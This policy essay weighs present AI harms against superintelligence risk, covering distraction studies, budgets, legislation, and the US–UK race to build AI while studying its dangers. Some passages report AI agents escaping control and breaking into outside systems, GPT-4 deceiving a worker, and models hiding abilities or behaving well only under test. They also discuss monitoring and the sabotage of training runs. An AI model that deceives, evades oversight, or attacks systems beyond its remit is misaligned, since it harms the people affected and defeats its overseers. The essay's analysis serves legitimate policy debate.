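In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2023), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that the harms AI already causes deserve attention over talk of human extinction. Their examples included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. In 2020, for instance, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shop thief, a harm that research on aligning superintelligence would not have prevented.

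In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors replied in a statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted one of the co-authors, Margaret Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

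Critics also suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products look powerful and drawing attention away from complaints. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender repeated this charge to the BBC in May 2026, naming environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers as the neglected harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of existential risk caused the boom in AI investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the resulting rush to build AI made people more afraid. The paper accepts that executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from present harms. But not all companies welcome the fear. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that in September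 2026, many people in the industry opposed the "doomers" while companies spent millions on lobbying and advertising.

Distraction could affect public opinion, budgets or legislation, and each needs its own evidence.

### Public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people:

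- 3,000 Americans in February;
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May;
- 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human survival. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

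The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the June experiment, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result suggested that the extinction headlines reduced concern about present harms. In May, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of significance. The larger June experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so a true drop as large as May's is unlikely.

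The experiments can't show the effects of years of alarming news coverage, and they took place before the incidents of 2026. They also can't show how governments behave, because a participant can rate both dangers as very serious, while a government has to divide a limited budget between them. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

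Talk of extinction may be a poor way to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who fear superintelligence therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

### Budgets and remits

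AISI is the critics' best example. Its 2023 testing plans covered biased outputs as well as loss of control, but when its name changed in 2025, it dropped its focus on bias and kept working on alignment. The Alignment Project was also several times larger than AISI's earlier grants, which mostly funded work on present harms.

This doesn't show that money was moved from bias research to alignment, because the new name was part of a wider turn towards national security. Discrimination is also still illegal in Britain, whatever AISI studies, and an employer that uses biased software to reject applicants can break the Equality Act. But the equality regulator doesn't have AISI's engineers, so it may find the bias harder to prove.

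The American cuts went further. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. In July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove both subjects from its guidance on managing AI risks. The White House ordered DARPA's research on AI control in the same plan, but the administration had opposed work on the other two subjects for its own reasons and would probably have cut it even if nobody had been worried about superintelligence.

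Attention to superintelligence would clearly come at the expense of present harms if a government cancelled a study of biased hiring software and gave the money to alignment researchers. No such transfer is publicly known in Britain or the United States, but published budgets are rarely detailed enough to rule one out. Governments could make the question easier to settle by reporting separately what they spend on addressing discrimination, misuse and loss of control.

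More research addresses present harms than the risks of superintelligence. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay by AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also compares more than 400 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft with about 125 alignment researchers at all companies combined, though the 125 is a rough guess based on a 2022 projection. Even if both estimates are right, governments could still favor superintelligence over present harms when they allocate new money.

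### Legislation

Places with laws on frontier AI don't seem to have done less about present harms, which suggests that those laws haven't crowded out other AI laws.

| Place | Law on frontier AI | Examples of laws on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | the same Act bans social scoring and some uses of face recognition |
| California | SB 53 | companion chatbots and deepfake pornography (2025) |
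| New York | RAISE Act | companion chatbots and disclosure of personalised pricing (2025) |
| Illinois | safety audit law | AI in job interviews (2019) and employment discrimination (2024) |
| US Congress | none | sexual deepfakes (2025) |
| Britain | none | creating sexual deepfakes (2025) |

The most likely explanation is that some legislatures are more willing to regulate AI of every kind. The comparison therefore can't show that frontier AI laws help people who suffer present harms, or that passing those laws didn't come at the expense of other bills.

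Some bills and laws on present harms have failed or been delayed, but each of the following cases has an explanation that doesn't involve superintelligence. Two weeks after signing SB 53, California's governor vetoed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to fire people, saying it was too broad. Colorado, which had no frontier AI law, passed a broad act against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and postponed it a year later. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems after companies lobbied for relief and the technical standards were late.

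Competition for time is a more serious worry in Congress. In September 2026, dozens of members were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, with few working days left before the midterm elections. A debate about extinction could easily have taken up time needed for a bill on biased hiring. But Hindustan Times reported little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass a law on AI models either.

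### Research that serves both ends

Several researchers have argued that people who focus on present harms and people who focus on superintelligence have more in common than they think. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) calls the divide a mistake. Present policies and research habits will shape how people handle more powerful AI, so anyone worried about the distant future should care about them. People working on privacy or bias can use long-range forecasts to see which problems are likely to grow.

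Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, replaced the two camps with four separate questions:

- How advanced is the AI?
- How far ahead are its effects?
- How certain are they?
- How extreme could they be?

Even simple AI systems can cause long-term harm. If software that assesses welfare claims keeps wrongly rejecting poor families, for example, the resulting inequality could last for generations. A funder that sorts every proposal into "near-term" or "long-term" might neglect a study of such software.

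Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed a practical solution from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Governments did this when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One of the paper's examples is a policy against AI-generated disinformation. Some would support it to protect the next election, and others because a society that can't agree on basic facts would handle a crisis over advanced AI badly.

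Interpretability research may also help with both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. A method that reveals what a model's decisions depend on could expose a hiring program that marks down women, and might also expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can break down as AI changes, or become too vague to matter. For example, everyone can support "responsible AI" without agreeing to a single test. Some projects address only present harms or only superintelligence. AISI's theorem about debate between AI systems will not help anyone the police have wrongly arrested, so funders still have to make some choices.

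### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not plan around superintelligence at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people had to build products and reorganise their work. If AI follows that pattern, they argue, discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than an AI takeover.

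They want governments to build resilience, which means being able to limit damage whatever causes it. For example, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a biological weapon, whether or not the buyer used AI. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Such limits might help to contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power and leave many businesses dependent on the same few models. Releasing models openly would spread power and reduce that dependence, but might make a superintelligence harder to contain.

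Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund more research on AI risks, including studies of how criminals actually use AI, so their argument does not support cutting it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further observations settled the matter. That comparison is a good argument for funding research on misalignment.

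AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor take the danger of AI damaging social trust seriously, even though that danger is also uncertain. It also disputed their view that AI will spread slowly, citing a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. If AI spread quickly, people would have less time to learn from small failures. The two sides agree on many policies, including incident reporting, transparency and protection for whistleblowers.

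The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but not the one about safety. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their case on misuse had never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise. But they estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so restrictions delay misuse only briefly. They blamed governments for investing too little in resilience, which requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies.

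### What 2026 added

October's PHP flaws support the case for resilience, since faster repairs and better backups would have helped whether an AI model or a human hacker had found the flaws.

Other events of 2026 are harder to fit into the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the risks to come mainly from the use of AI, not its development, but both OpenAI's agents and Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during tests. Caution among businesses that use AI can't prevent such attacks.

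These incidents also weaken the distinction between present harms and future dangers. Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face when she criticised the 2023 letter for ignoring active harms. Three years later, AI agents acting outside their developer's control broke into that company's systems. Loss of control now has victims, though governments still treat them differently from other people harmed by AI. California, for example, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but a wrongful arrest like Williams's would not count as one. A wider reporting system would cost little compared with a research programme and could collect evidence about both kinds of harm.

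## Can a government study the danger while racing to build the technology?

Britain and the United States already study the dangers of advanced AI while racing to build it, and sometimes set out both aims in the same document. A government can pay one team to build a system and another to look for its faults, but the aims conflict when the second team finds something that ought to slow down the first. The White House has said that it will not slow down.

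### Two aims, side by side

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to create a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to acquire AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commissioners wanted multi-year contracts for AI and cloud companies, and top priority for the project in getting supplies. Congress has not created the programme.

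A year later, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, though the mission aims at scientific discovery, not AGI. The Department of Energy has since announced 278 awards totaling up to $5 billion, according to Mark Skinner of SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy. Universities lead 168 of them. Some of the mission is protective, including work on detecting biological threats early that the National Institutes of Health will support.

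In the opening of his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump credited America's lead partly to its refusal to burden companies with regulation, but also warned that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. In October he told the Super Intelligence Force, whose officials have to report to him on the risks of AI, to also "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

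Britain also studies the danger while promoting the technology, though in a milder form. Its Sovereign AI unit has £500 million to invest in British AI companies, about twice AISI's regular funding over four years. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* names Callosum, which makes software for running AI on different kinds of chips, as the first company to receive an investment. Start-ups can also get up to a million hours each on the chips in public supercomputers. Most of the first recipients build products for particular fields, such as drug discovery, so Britain is competing more for a share of the industry than to reach AGI first.

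### Does a lead buy safety?

Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, sees no conflict between studying the danger and racing to build the technology. "Being first will better enable us to address those risks," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. That is true only if America is more careful than its rivals, can keep its lead, and uses that lead to make AI safer.

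There is some reason to worry about how careful China would be, because it publishes little about its spending on alignment and its companies release powerful models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. But American models caused the best-documented escapes of 2026, and Chinese regulators have written about loss of control in more detail than most governments. Chinese companies may have had similar incidents and not disclosed them, so the public record doesn't show which country is more careful. If both are about equally careless, the country that builds the technology first will also be the first to have an accident with it.

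The lead may also be too short. Trump has put it at a year or more, while AISI found that the best Chinese open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and halve their pace to work on safety, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. China catches up after a year. The Americans' progress in that year would have taken six months at full speed, so the lead has given them six extra months for safety work. They would have less time if China stole the newest model.

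The argument is weakest in assuming that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slowdown so that safety work could catch up. Trump replied that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), and gave America's lead over China as the reason. A country that slows down for safety gives up some of its lead. It can still use the time to improve security and testing, which the administration has asked companies to do voluntarily, but that benefit is much smaller than the one Clayton argues for.

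A race also increases the risk that at least one project loses control of its AI. If each project independently has a 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two projects and 41% with five. A lead helps only if it makes the other projects stop or become safer.

### The case against a Manhattan Project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes the rivalry with China as seriously as the commission did, but rejects its plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt chaired Congress's earlier commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI. They expect that a huge government computing centre in the desert would be visible to satellites and vulnerable to attack. China would have reason to stop the project whether or not it worked, because a superintelligence would threaten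 everyone if the Americans lost control of it, and could let them dominate China if they kept control.

They think this mutual fear could keep the peace, much as nuclear deterrence did. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power watches its rivals' most dangerous projects and is ready to sabotage them. A power might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and use missiles only as a last resort. Since every power knows this, no power would try to build superintelligence alone.

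Deterrence of this kind depends on spotting a dangerous project in time, which is difficult if the crucial advance is an idea rather than a building. It could also start a conflict by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which makes sabotage easier to hide. For the same reason, a government whose training run failed because of a software bug might think a rival had attacked it.

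Jim Mitre of RAND described the wider difficulty to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists what AGI might bring:

- a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives one country a decisive advantage;
- a broader shift in the balance of power;
- help for amateurs who want to make weapons of mass destruction;
- AI systems that act as independent agents, beyond human control;
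- instability between countries as they compete.

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. An official worried about wonder weapons would want to use the model for cyber operations immediately, before China had its own, while one worried about independent agents would want to isolate it for months of tests. China might take either response as preparation for an attack.

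While racing to build the atomic bomb, the original Manhattan Project also studied whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, as some of its physicists feared. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. The study could have stopped the project, because someone had set a limit and physicists could calculate whether the bomb met it. Nobody can yet calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and the US government hasn't said what chance it would accept. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might tolerate a risk of 10% or more, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

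### Does safety research speed up the race?

Some people who fear superintelligence worry that safety research hastens its arrival. They argue that customers hesitate to use unreliable AI, that safety research makes it more reliable, and that the extra sales pay for more powerful models. British ministers use the first two points as a reason to fund the research. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said alignment research tackles that barrier directly, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

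The best example is a method for training models on people's judgements of their answers, which Paul Christiano, now at CAISI, helped develop as alignment research. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method made models better at following instructions, which helped make ChatGPT usable by the public and helped start the commercial rush that safety researchers now worry about.

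Each part of the argument has limits. Many organisations use AI even though it is unreliable, so unreliability does little to slow its adoption. The Pentagon's use of AI grew without anyone having solved alignment. About 80,000 people in the department used AI before it introduced its AI platform, which has up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

Not all safety research makes a product better. A method for detecting models that hide their abilities may delay a release, and a way to inspect a foreign data centre is of no use to chatbot customers. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish problems with a clear technical solution, such as making current models follow instructions, from the much messier problem of steering a population of AI systems that keep improving one another. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to work on the first kind. Public funding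 is also small compared with the companies' own budgets, so it probably does little to speed them up.

Even safety research that speeds up AI development can be worth funding. Suppose a project brings a dangerous system forward by a month but reduces the chance of disaster from 10% to 9%. The project is worthwhile unless people could have used the lost month to reduce the chance by more than one percentage point. Since nobody knows these numbers, a sensible rule is to give priority to research that no company would pay for. This rule also follows from the public-good argument for funding safety research.

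### Can companies help to pay for research on themselves?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon back Britain's Alignment Project, and some of them make the models that AISI tests. OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the project's 60 grants at their average size. If a future round relied on similar sums, AISI might hesitate to publish something that would annoy a donor. The companies could also influence the research in less visible ways, by choosing which models to share or by hiring the researchers.

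The project's expert advisory board includes Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. He knows the field well, and the advisory board doesn't choose the grants. But OpenAI also helps to fund this public project, so the public should be able to see how the project handles conflicts of interest.

Besides the project's independent selection panel, governments have rules on job moves and investments. For up to two years after leaving government, British officials may need permission to join a company. US law generally bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. These rules address shares and job offers better than habits of thought. Someone who spent years at an AI company may share its assumptions about which risks are realistic, but may also know where to look for problems that outsiders would miss.

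The limited evidence suggests that corporate money hasn't silenced AISI. It published a detailed account of how Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, although Anthropic supports the Alignment Project and supplies the models. No company is known to have blocked a grant or a finding. That is only weak reassurance, because the public wouldn't know if AISI had decided not to run a test.

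The clearest interference has come from government rather than from companies. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. CAISI also has to promote American AI abroad while looking for its faults. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974. After years of complaints that it was too lenient, Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. Congress could also remove promotion from CAISI's duties.

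### Banning superintelligence instead

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, propose to end the race by law. They presented their bill on 23 September 2026, while China's president was travelling to Washington. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

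The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence and could use export controls to stop others from building it.

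The scope of the ban is uncertain. In their summary, Sanders and Casar include systems that only match human abilities, so the ban would begin at AGI. But Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as covering AI that exceeds human cognition. It also says the bill would ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. GPT-4 deceived a human worker in a test in 2023, so a literal reading could cover many models already on sale.

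A government would still need risk research under such a ban. Somebody would have to test whether a system could disempower humanity, and the new department would have to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Nobody yet knows how to remove them reliably. Whether the research would be lawful depends on its type. The sponsors' summary has no exemption for safety research, so the judgements below are only a guide to where disputes would probably arise.

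| Research | Use under a ban | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory of alignment | making permitted AI safer, and preparing for a country that ignores the ban | lawful |
| Tests of existing models | deciding which systems the ban covers | lawful if the models are |
| Detecting secret training in data centres | checking that other countries comply | lawful |
| Training a model to deceive, to see whether monitors catch it | improving the monitors | doubtful, because the model would have a banned ability |
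| Using very advanced AI to do alignment research | faster progress on theory | doubtful, and probably paused |

Other bans allow such work. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries keep small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals to develop protection against them. A ban on superintelligence could likewise license a few secure laboratories, although a superintelligence, unlike a nerve agent, might try to escape. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict research more directly, through a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The prohibited research could include some work that the paper's authors consider valuable for safety.

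The bill has little chance of passing in the current Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Even if the next Congress passed a new version, Trump could veto it. Some campaigners for stronger rules are also unconvinced. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

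### Why the White House refuses to slow down

The administration's main reason is China. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in Ireland in September, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital officer, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament". This is a reasonable objection to America stopping alone, including through the domestic pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, but not to a joint slowdown that both countries could verify. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such a slowdown is possible, because armies want the abilities that a pause would forbid and each side would suspect the other of cheating. Better inspection methods would weaken that objection, so a government in a race has good reason to fund research on them.

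Trump also dismisses the danger, calling the warnings a "hoax" and saying that robots are not going to take over the world. If he is right, slowing down has drawbacks and no benefit. But his own officials have told companies to stop their models from breaking into other people's systems, so the administration accepts at least the milder form of the problem.

Others in Trump's circle distrust the people giving the warnings. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors. He added that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The suspicion is fair, since established companies often do benefit from regulation. But a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't,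 which is why Amodei asked for common standards and negotiations with China.

Trump argues that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. But existing laws mostly apply after an attack, as in California's case against OpenAI, and Trump has tried to reduce the rules that apply beforehand. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) orders the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court when they conflict with Trump's policy of "global AI dominance" through light regulation.
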